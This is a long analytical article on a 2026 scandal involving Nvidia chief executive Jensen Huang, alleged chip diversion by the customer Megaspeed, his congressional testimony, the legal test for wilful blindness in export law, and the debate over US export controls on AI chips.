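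The Supreme Court set the current test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Global-Tech's Hong Kong subsidiary bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied all but its cosmetic features and sold the copies to American companies. It also hired a lawyer to look for patents that the design might infringe, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer, and he missed SEB's patent. The subsidiary later argued that it had not known about the patent.

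The court ruled against it by eight votes to one. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. It is not enough that the defendant knew of a substantial risk, which is recklessness, or should have known of the risk but did not, which is negligence.

The export regulations define knowledge somewhat more broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts or conscious disregard of facts he already has. A seller can therefore "know" about a diversion even if he did nothing to avoid learning more.

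The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who has little business background or who declines routine installation. In its guidance, the bureau tells companies, "Do not self-blind." Sellers can generally rely on what a buyer says, but they have to look into any warning sign they see.

Suppose an American company sells 40 laboratory centrifuges to a new trading firm in Dubai. The firm has no laboratory or website, pays in advance and declines installation. It then ships the machines to Iran, which US rules forbid without a licence.

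| State of mind | What the American sales manager did | Did he "know" under the export rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The buyer told him the machines were going to Iran, and he shipped them | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | He thought they were almost certainly going to Iran, so he cancelled a site visit and told his staff not to ask | Yes |
| Recklessness | He saw a real risk, did not look into it and shipped | Only if he was aware that diversion was highly probable |
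| Negligence | He never noticed the warning signs | Probably not, though officials may doubt that he noticed nothing |

Nvidia's liability depends heavily on what it knew. A company can owe a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without knowing that anything was wrong, but only if its own sale needed a licence. Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed before November 2026 needed one only if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. In that case, Nvidia could owe penalties even if Megaspeed deceived it. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent but later moved chips to China, Nvidia would be liable mainly if it knew. Criminal cases are harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

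Nvidia may also be treated as having known more than Jensen Huang did, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. His ignorance would therefore not necessarily protect the company.

### The House interview of 1 December

In the first week of November, the Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the House Intelligence Committee and the Select Committee on China asked Jensen Huang for a closed-door briefing. The Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, later withdrew from the joint interview and plans to hold its own. That left Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, who chair the other two committees, and their senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Ro Khanna. In the joint interview, members asked Jensen Huang about Alice Huang's alleged intelligence ties.

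The Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, met Jensen Huang separately for 45 minutes on 2 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview* (2026). When reporters asked whether he trusted Huang, Himes said there was "a little bit of an inconsistency" in a man with an IQ of 150 who is apparently indispensable.

Reports of the House session's length range from just under 11 hours to more than 12, perhaps because some include breaks. Besides the 138 answers of "I do not recall", the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 122 of "I don't know", for a combined average of about one per page of the transcript. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that an unidentified questioner asked, "Mr. Huang, do you have a memory disorder?"

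Many of the gaps concerned Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority complained that, despite having 27 days to prepare, he did not recall or know how many AI chips Nvidia had sold the company, whether it had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it or on Alice Huang, or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. He said he had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, but did not recall the details. He also did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips.

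The totals are a poor measure of how evasive he was. Members asked some questions many times, and each repetition could add to the count. A witness also has good reason to be cautious when the Justice Department is investigating a former customer and a false statement to Congress is a crime. Saying that he does not recall a number is safer than guessing wrong, although pretending to forget is also a crime.

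Some of Huang's answers are harder to accept. On 29 October he said publicly that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Thirty-three days later he said he did not know how many Nvidia had sold. He may have been repeating a subordinate's assurance in October, but that would mean he vouched for a count without knowing the total.

Meeks asked Jensen Huang whether Alice Huang had ever urged him to oppose tighter export controls or to lobby Trump to allow H200 or Blackwell sales. He replied, "Absolutely not, sir," according to Mollman. He said that senior Chinese officials, with whom he has had direct contact, had not asked for this either. He was less certain whether Alice Huang had ever been present while he was talking or texting with Trump: "Not that I recall, sir." His memory was clearest where a clear answer helped him, though most people would also find it easier to rule out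 a request like that than to remember who was in the room during a phone call.

The members also asked about politics. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's ballroom donation had nothing to do with Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. He said someone at the White House had asked for the money, but he did not know who, only that it was not Trump. He acknowledged speaking to Trump between the committees' request and the interview, but said they had not discussed that he was going to testify.

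### How the transcript compares with the lawmakers' summaries

Members of Congress gave the first accounts of the interview, and the transcript, released on 4 December, is in places more favourable to Huang. The Republican majority had written that he did not know how much revenue Megaspeed brought in, but he put the sales at "a few billion dollars" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). That figure is vague but roughly matches the press estimates.

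The majority had also written that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his devices in China. According to NPR, when members first asked him about this, he said, "I do not believe so." They then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in a room with her while his devices were there, and he said he believed he had, in Shanghai in 2024. That would have given her a chance to use them, but nothing he said shows that she did. The exchange reflects badly on him because his first answer gave the wrong impression and he corrected it only when asked a more specific question.

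Members also gave different accounts of Jensen Huang's answers on smuggling. Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips "had been diverted to China", according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* in The New Indian Express. In its summary that evening, the Republican majority said only that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it.

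The transcript of Jensen Huang's answers about his security clearance is worse for him than the majority's summary. The majority wrote in its 1 December summary that he did not recall whether he had an active clearance. But when members asked whether he had held one during the affair, he answered, "I believe so." He could not name the type of clearance or the agency that had granted it, and he did not recall telling the government about Alice Huang. People with clearances generally have to report intimate relationships with foreign citizens. CNN's sources said that his 2019 clearance was no longer active, but it may have lapsed after the affair began. Government records should show the dates of his clearance and whether he reported her.

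### The charge of "willful blindness"

Mast first made the accusation on the evening of the interview, when he told reporters that Jensen Huang had shown "a willful blindness to the crossroads of national security and his chips". He and Moolenaar repeated it when they released the transcript, this time accusing Huang of blindness "to his role in our national security".

In law, wilful blindness concerns a specific fact, such as the shipment of Megaspeed's chips to Shanghai. Mast's version is much broader and amounts to saying that Jensen Huang preferred not to think about espionage or the military uses of his products. A congressman does not have to use the legal meaning, and Congress can legitimately worry about a chief executive who avoids thinking about these things, but no court could convict anyone on that basis.

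The evidence the chairmen cite fits their broader charge quite well. Captions to the transcript excerpts in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) describe Huang as saying he had no knowledge of the Ministry of State Security or the Chinese laws that oblige citizens to cooperate with it. He also said he had never spoken about Chinese espionage during his time in Taiwan. According to the Foreign Affairs majority, he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying and did not know that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips.

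On 1 December, Moolenaar called Jensen Huang "very naive about the challenge we face from China". That is hard to reconcile with wilful blindness, which requires a person to suspect the thing he avoids learning. Moolenaar also said he had a hard time believing the testimony, so he may have meant that Huang was pretending to be naive.

Jensen Huang's written statement to the Senate is hard to reconcile with complete ignorance of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology. He told the House that he was not aware of this interest, but two days later he acknowledged to the Senate that China, like other global powers, wanted the most advanced AI chips. Both statements could be true if he thought of China only as a buyer and a competitor. But someone who knows that a government wants something it cannot buy could easily expect its spies to look for it.

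### Where Tim Teter's account differed

Teter answered questions from the same four members for nine hours on 2 December. Mast said afterwards that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Jensen Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). In his own statement, Moolenaar listed "multiple discrepancies" on security policies, chip diversion and the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Moolenaar*).

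On 4 December, the committees released only Jensen Huang's transcript. The public knows Teter's account only through the members' descriptions, most of which are too general to check.

| Subject | Jensen Huang | Teter, as members described his testimony | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for export compliance | It was Teter's | "It really wasn't him" | Yes |
| Devices on trips to China | He took his own laptop and phone | He takes loaner devices as standard practice | No, since each described his own habits |
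| Revenue from Megaspeed and sizes of customers | "A few billion dollars" from Megaspeed; many details not known | Different, according to Mast, who gave no figures | Unclear |
| Diversion and military use | He did not deny reports of smuggling and was unaware of military use | Different, according to Moolenaar, who gave no details | Unclear |

The only specific contradiction members have described is about who was in charge. Mast said that Jensen Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meeks told reporters that Teter had then denied being the person really in charge. Moolenaar complained that Teter contradicted himself on this and passed responsibility to his subordinates.

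The two men may have been describing the same arrangement. In many large companies, the general counsel supervises the compliance department, while one of his subordinates decides whether to approve a customer. Asked who was responsible, a chief executive would name the general counsel, who would name the subordinate. Organisation charts and Nvidia's written policies should show who had the authority. But even if both witnesses were honest, Nvidia had a serious problem if nobody at the top believed he was responsible for checking Megaspeed.

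Two other parts of Teter's testimony reveal more about what Jensen Huang knew, although neither necessarily contradicts him. According to Moolenaar, Teter described a call with Jensen Huang and Alice Huang about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. Teter did not know then that the two had a personal relationship. The investigation concerned false statements to suppliers, so Jensen Huang had at least one clear warning about the company. The call probably took place after investigators took Alice Huang's passport in June 2025, the month in which Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

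Huang brought his chief lawyer, Teter, into the conversation, which someone avoiding the facts would not normally do. But according to Mast, Teter was missing a crucial fact, as he did not realise "the client was Mr Huang's girlfriend". Had he known, he might have insisted that somebody else deal with Megaspeed.

The other incident is Alice Huang's reported request for a job at Nvidia handling government relations in China. According to Meeks, Teter testified that Jensen Huang told him about the request during Trump's trip to China in May 2026. Teter advised against it. Meeks was astonished that the request came after Megaspeed had come under suspicion. If US officials are right about her, the job would have made a Chinese intelligence asset Nvidia's link to the Chinese government. But she could also have wanted it because she had left Megaspeed and needed work. Jensen Huang again consulted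 his lawyer, and no report suggests that Nvidia gave her the job.

Members also disagreed about how candid Teter was. Mast called him "beyond forthright", while Moolenaar said that he could not give straight answers about export compliance or companies linked to Alice Huang. Both are Republican committee chairmen who sat through the same session, so there is good reason to wait for the transcript before judging. Teter told them that he, too, had never heard of the Ministry of State Security. Moolenaar also said that Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party not to bring critical technology to the United States, made to win approval for Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. IANS notes that no public filing confirms this description.

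Nvidia did not accept that the two men had contradicted each other. It said Teter's testimony "builds upon Jensen's extensive testimony yesterday" and that he had answered questions about its compliance programme and described new security measures. The published parts of the company's statement do not address who was responsible.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the only witness, for about three hours at a public hearing. Each senator had six minutes, which left little time to follow up on incomplete answers.

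Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened by promising to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". He told Jensen Huang that the truth was an innocent man's best defence and that Huang could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents, records and correspondence about the matter, however tangential.

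A preservation demand makes it much harder for a company to explain the later loss of a document as an accident, though it does not oblige the company to hand anything over. Jensen Huang had told the House that he routinely deleted messages and had changed the settings for some of them. Deleting messages out of habit is usually lawful, but deleting relevant ones after learning of an official investigation can be obstruction. He has known since at least 29 October that US officials were examining Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Nobody has publicly established when he last deleted any of the relevant messages.

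Scott noted the past tense in Jensen Huang's written statement that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and hoped it meant that Jensen Huang now had serious doubts. He asked whether Megaspeed or someone else was smuggling chips. Jensen Huang acknowledged that smuggling was taking place, but then talked about the complicated supply chain and its "sources of leakages". The exchange ended without an answer about Megaspeed. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reproduces it.

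Warren's opening statement was the most direct accusation of the day. She said that Jensen Huang was not "some bumbling fool" and that his lies were part of a deliberate strategy to sell chips to front companies for China. She listed four of them:

- He said that there was no need to worry about China's military getting Nvidia's chips, while the company sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies.
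- He said that there was no evidence of smuggling when The New York Times had already reported it on its front page.
- He said that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips.
- He lied about his affair with Alice Huang.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so Warren has to show that Huang knew. Her first example is the weakest, because he was mostly giving an opinion about what China's military would do. "Chinese military companies" may also mean firms on a Pentagon list, and that list does not by itself ban chip sales to them. The Pentagon added Tencent to the list in January 2025, and the government later approved H200 sales to the company.

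Huang's denial of smuggling is stronger evidence for Warren. The New York Times had described an open trade in smuggled Nvidia chips in August 2024, nine months before he said there was no evidence of diversion. He may have distrusted the reports, but somebody had probably told him about them. Nvidia's count for the government had been 50,000 chips too low, so his assurance on the third point was at best careless unless he had a later and better count. He concealed the affair for a long time and his early answers about it were misleading, but Warren quoted no statement in which he denied it.

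Mollman and Feldman report that Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, suggested Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. In legal terms, this is close to accusing him of recklessness, meaning that he saw the risk and assumed it would not matter. It is the mildest of the serious accusations and does not require that he had secret knowledge or deliberately avoided the truth. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas for Nvidia board members.

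The directors would be useful witnesses because they know what Jensen Huang told them about Alice Huang and when, and what the administration told them before they reinstated him. They may know much less about Megaspeed's chips. The committee authorised a subpoena that day for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear, but none for the directors.

### The case for Jensen Huang and Nvidia

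*6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) opens with what Huang told the senators: "I made statements that were truthful." Some parts of his defence are strong.

Nvidia looked into Megaspeed. Huang told the House that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of smuggling, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before The New York Times published its first long article about Megaspeed. This is difficult to reconcile with wilful blindness, which requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The inspections would be weaker evidence against wilful blindness if Nvidia had designed them to find nothing, but no public evidence suggests that.

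Huang also had reason to rely on other people. Nvidia has tens of thousands of employees, and about 60 people report directly to him. Megaspeed spent billions over several years, but this was a small part of Nvidia's revenue, which now exceeds $100 billion a quarter. He testified that he learned of the "no sell" decision only afterwards and did not know the reason for it. Megaspeed differed from most customers of its size, which a chief executive might well leave to his staff, because Huang knew its former chief executive intimately and had joined at least one call about its legal troubles.

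The Commerce Department also took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after American agents inspected it, even though some officials had access to intercepts that Nvidia never saw. If officials who knew more than Nvidia were not sure enough to act, it is harder to argue that Nvidia must have known. A counterargument is that officials may have been waiting for a criminal case, while a seller with doubts can stop selling.

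Jensen Huang told the House that it had "never crossed my mind" that Alice Huang might be working for Chinese intelligence. No public evidence contradicts this. The government did not formally warn him, and people having an affair have an obvious reason to think well of each other. It is also not a crime to fail to suspect a lover of spying.

In his written statement to the Senate, Huang said that he had concentrated on engineering and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He promised stronger security policies and training, and said that Nvidia had created the post of vice president of global intelligence. This amounts to admitting poor judgement while denying knowledge, which in legal terms is closer to negligence than to wilful blindness.

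The Justice Department has so far treated Nvidia as a witness. It subpoenaed the company in that role, Stanciuc reports, and a department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia, though prosecutors could still change their view. Trump said on 4 December that he had seen nothing criminal in the Senate testimony, but he supports Huang and helped him get his job back.

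Nvidia's own inquiry has been less helpful to the defence. On 4 December, shortly before the House released the transcript, the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its investigation into his actions had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. It also delayed its quarterly filing. The finding makes Nvidia's assurances about its internal checks less convincing, though it does not show that its export compliance failed. Mast had already said that Nvidia's checks on customers were probably good enough for "a video game company making chips" but not for one whose products affect national security.

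### Facts, memory and judgement

Records should exist on some of the disputed facts: who was responsible for export compliance, how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, whether Jensen Huang's clearance was active, and what he told his general counsel about Alice Huang. Investigators could still establish these facts even though the witnesses did not remember them.

It is much harder to establish whether he really forgot what he said he had forgotten. A document showing that he once knew the number of chips would not prove that he remembered it on 1 December. An email from late November in which he discussed the number would be far more damaging. His lawyers presumably prepared him for the interview, but their conversations are normally confidential.

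Other disputes are matters of judgement that no document can settle, such as how closely Nvidia should have checked a new and fast-growing customer, and how far a chip company should leave national security to the government. Jensen Huang says that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. According to the Select Committee on China, he even said that he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale was legal. His decision to take his own phone and laptop to China is easier to judge. It was a mistake, and his general counsel's habits suggest that Nvidia had the means to avoid it.

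The legal question is narrower than any of these, because it concerns what a seller knew at the time of the sale. Nvidia says that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and anything it learned later from journalists or Singapore's investigators cannot show that it knew about any diversion when it made those sales. Before then, Nvidia had approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days. Megaspeed had no track record, its founders had run businesses in China, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. Several of these are warning signs that a careful seller would have followed up. No public evidence shows that anyone at Nvidia concluded from them that diversion was highly probable, or told Jensen Huang so.

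## What the affair means for export controls

Even if every allegation about Alice Huang is true, the affair settles less about export policy than many politicians now suggest. If she worked for Chinese intelligence, the US government failed to protect an executive who often spoke to the president. If Megaspeed shipped chips to Shanghai, checks by both Nvidia and the Commerce Department failed. But neither finding would end the older dispute over whether selling chips to China helps or harms the United States.

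Even if the allegations are false, much about the export controls still needs fixing. Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba, quite possibly within the rules of the time. Nvidia gave the US government a count of Megaspeed's chips that was 50,000 too low, and prosecutors have brought six other cases over smuggled semiconductors.

Since October, people have used the affair to argue that the United States should sell China fewer chips, depend less on sellers to check their own customers, and re-examine past decisions that favoured Nvidia. The affair gives the most support to the argument for depending less on sellers' checks and the least to the argument for selling fewer chips.

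### The case for selling fewer chips

Tim Scott told the Senate hearing on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren and John Moolenaar also want tighter limits. Their case assumes that computing power limits what AI developers can build, that Chinese companies cannot make enough good chips at home, that China's military benefits from what those companies develop, and that the United States can keep the chips out.

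Moolenaar has focused on the military. In January 2026 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia had helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that China's armed forces later used DeepSeek's models. He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped DeepSeek. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee the same month that H200 sales would speed up China's military modernisation, from nuclear weapons to cyber operations.

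The affair adds a little to this case. If the Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang partly so that Nvidia would push for sales of its best chips, somebody in Beijing thought those chips were worth an intelligence operation. The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence of the chips' value. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI developers were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would respond to the scandal by restricting remote access. They would have had less reason to if Huawei's chips could easily do the same work.

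### Jensen Huang's case for selling more

Jensen Huang argued against tighter controls in a five-page statement to the House on 1 December, in which he also denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information. He accepted that "national security must set the boundaries", as Stanciuc reports. He has made much the same argument in public since 2023.

Jensen Huang wants the world, including China, to build on American technology, because developers write their programs for the chips they have and changing chips later is expensive. He often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they work on Nvidia's hardware, their models and tools will run best on American chips wherever people use them. If they have to work on Huawei's, they will improve Huawei's software, and customers in other countries may then find a Chinese system cheap and good enough to buy.

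He also says the controls help Huawei directly, because they remove its strongest competitor from its home market. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Huawei can spend the money it earns from Nvidia's former customers on better chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended H20 sales in 2025 with the same argument.

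Jensen Huang has said that China's military would avoid relying on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. He also argues that revenue from China funds the research that keeps Nvidia ahead.

Others oppose new limits for economic reasons. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should keep chip restrictions out of the annual defence bill because they would harm the American chip industry. In July, China's government called the proposed limits a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

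### The replies, and where the two sides really differ

Pottinger answered the Huawei argument in a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article written with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to produce enough of them even for its own companies. They also noted that no significant cluster of Huawei's AI chips existed outside China. A company that cannot meet demand at home will not soon take over foreign markets. Their evidence is now almost two years old, however, and Huawei has had time to expand since then.

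Beijing's policy also weakens Jensen Huang's argument. China is already reserving much of its market for domestic chipmakers, and some 600,000 H200s are being held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. If Washington let Nvidia sell more chips, that alone would not win those customers from Huawei. Huang could reply that the controls drove Beijing to this policy. He may well be right, but lifting them now would not necessarily reverse it.

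Huang's argument about research money has become weak, because Nvidia is already hugely profitable with only about 2 per cent of its revenue coming from licensed sales to China. His point about the military is a prediction, and it leaves out an indirect route. Moolenaar's evidence on DeepSeek suggests that an army that would never buy an Nvidia server may still use a model that a private company trained on one.

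The software argument is the strongest part of Huang's case. Much of the dispute depends on how soon China can make good chips in large numbers. A ban gains the United States little time and gives Huawei a protected market if China needs only two years, but if it needs eight, Chinese developers would be short of computing power while AI may be changing a great deal. People on both sides state their estimates with more confidence than the public evidence supports.

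### A compromised advocate can still be right

On 12 November, Moolenaar told reporters that Jensen Huang had been among the strongest opponents of export controls and that the scandal "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

Suppose the director of a ferry company tells a government that a planned bridge will cost twice the official estimate. Reporters later discover that a foreign shipyard, which hopes to sell him more ferries, has been paying him. The government should recheck his figures, but the payments do not prove them wrong. If independent engineers reach the same estimate, he was right, whatever his motive.

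The discovery matters for any claim that the government accepted on his word. For example, if he said he had seen a secret report, officials should stop relying on that claim until they have seen the report themselves.

Anyone can check some of Jensen Huang's claims, such as whether Chinese researchers are moving to Huawei's software or how many chips Huawei makes. He made those arguments before the date he gives for meeting Alice Huang, and companies with no connection to her make them too. But his assurances that no chips were being diverted and that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips relied on information only Nvidia had. Officials would now have good reason to discount such assurances even if Alice Huang had never met a spy, mainly because the count was wrong.

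The same test applies to his opponents. Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, which is a reason to check his claims about Huawei's production. Those claims can be checked without trusting him.

### The case for relying less on sellers

Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". One argument for more oversight is that sellers have a conflict of interest, because they lose revenue when they find that a customer is cheating. Their legal liability also depends largely on what they knew, which gives them little reason to look hard for violations. Sellers may also be unable to see much, because their chips pass through server makers before reaching the customer.

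Megaspeed is an example of all three, even if it never diverted a chip. Nvidia approved the company within days, lost count of its indirect purchases and still defended it in public.

It would be hard to find anyone to replace the seller in checking customers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2023 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of South-east Asia and Australia. Nvidia knows its hardware and customers far better than such an officer could. The government also moved slowly over Megaspeed despite having better intelligence than Nvidia. A sensible reform would still make sellers check their customers, but would also make them send the government evidence that outsiders can verify, such as serial numbers and location records.

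Nvidia has moved some way towards this. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which had previously been voluntary. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that Nvidia will apply the new US rules on remote access worldwide.

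Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software covers about 100,000 chips so far, slightly fewer than the roughly 107,000 that one Megaspeed affiliate's reported spending would buy. The same article cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers with its own software. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the government could use the tool for audits, which would make it much more useful than further assurances from Nvidia.

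### The case for reopening past decisions

Members of Congress have called for a new review of the policy on selling advanced chips to China, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked Scott to question Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, together. Mollenkamp reports that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, told reporters he supported an investigation of Huang's possible influence on AI and chip policy. House Democrats want records that would show whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

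A review makes sense only if Jensen Huang affected the decisions and something was wrong with how he or the officials reached their positions. The first condition is easy to accept, since he lobbied for months before Trump allowed H200 sales. The evidence that Alice Huang shaped that lobbying is weak. But a review could be worthwhile even if she had no influence, because Trump owned Nvidia shares when he made the decision and had reportedly heard the intelligence about Jensen Huang by then.

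The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200 sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong all went out under this rule, American customers had to have received at least 1.2 million. The sales records should show whether Nvidia met that condition.

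The rule also makes the Chinese buyer responsible for keeping unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. After Megaspeed, that looks like a weak safeguard, because the buyer has even less reason than the seller to turn customers away.

A second decision to examine is the Trump administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden-era Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved an older licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. The bureau confirmed that it did, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June. If investigators find that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, the announcement would not exempt it from the requirement. The confusion might still help a seller who claims to have misunderstood the law, particularly in a criminal case.

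Officials could review the H200 policy without Jensen Huang's advice and still decide that it was right. Doing so now would cause little disruption, since Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China.

### The Commerce Department's November rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November, covering remote access and five additional countries, is the biggest policy change since the scandal began. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as rushing the rule into place days after Jensen Huang resigned. The department used an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period.

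The affair probably did more to speed up the rule than to prompt it. The rule is 132 pages long, and officials released it 17 days after The New York Times published the spying allegation, which is very little time to write it from scratch. According to Morrison Foerster, the industry had expected some of its provisions but not others.

The rule's authorship suggests a dispute inside the administration. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although writing export rules is the bureau's job. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that senior White House officials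 were then discussing whether to push Lutnick out, and that a growing number of lawmakers were criticising the administration for refusing to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies.

If the rule had existed in 2025, it would have covered the rental to Alibaba. Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. Even if each chip is counted at the performance score of the older H200, the total is about 277 million, and the rule's threshold is 12 million. Renting a twentieth of these chips to Chinese companies would have required a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when an operator changes the use of chips already abroad, so a company could not evade it by serving a local bank first and Alibaba later.

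The licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore might have mattered more. Megaspeed could keep buying during the roughly two years between the start of Commerce's investigation and the blacklisting. Under a licence requirement, nothing could have shipped until officials approved it, so a slow review would have held up Megaspeed's purchases. Officials could still have approved Megaspeed by mistake, but they would have had to ask who owned it.

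The rule still relies heavily on data centres and chip exporters, which must investigate their customers. The remote-access control depends on what the exporter knows, so a seller that asks few questions may still escape it.

### The bills in Congress

Congress was already working on stricter controls before the affair. In July 2026 lawmakers moved three bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Similar lobbying succeeded in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of that year's bill.

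**The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and includes language on remote access. Trump's policy already excludes Blackwell, so the ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind. By mid-2028, when the ban could expire, Blackwell may be about as dated as the H200 is now. The 30-day window resembles the procedure for foreign arms sales, under which Congress has never stopped a sale over a president's objection.

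The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Location tracking could have revealed a rack in Shanghai, but only if someone had connected the rack and left the software running. Inventory monitoring might have been more useful in Megaspeed's case, because it would have forced someone to account for the 50,000 uncounted chips.

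**The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened the servicing ban so that companies could continue this work with American permission. Although unrelated to Megaspeed, the act is the most direct answer to Jensen Huang's warning about Huawei, because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot get the machines will find it harder to fill the gap Nvidia leaves. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

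The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. The November rule instead controls the hardware and its use, which leaves it more open to legal challenge. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not one of the three bills in the defence package.

| Measure | Would it have caught the rental to Alibaba? | Would it have caught chips shipped to Shanghai? | Status on 4 December 2026 |
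|---|---|---|---|
| November rule | Yes, above the threshold | Possibly, by making officials vet the buyer first | In force |
| AI Overwatch Act | Possibly, through its remote-access language | No; such shipments were already illegal | Cleared for the defence bill |
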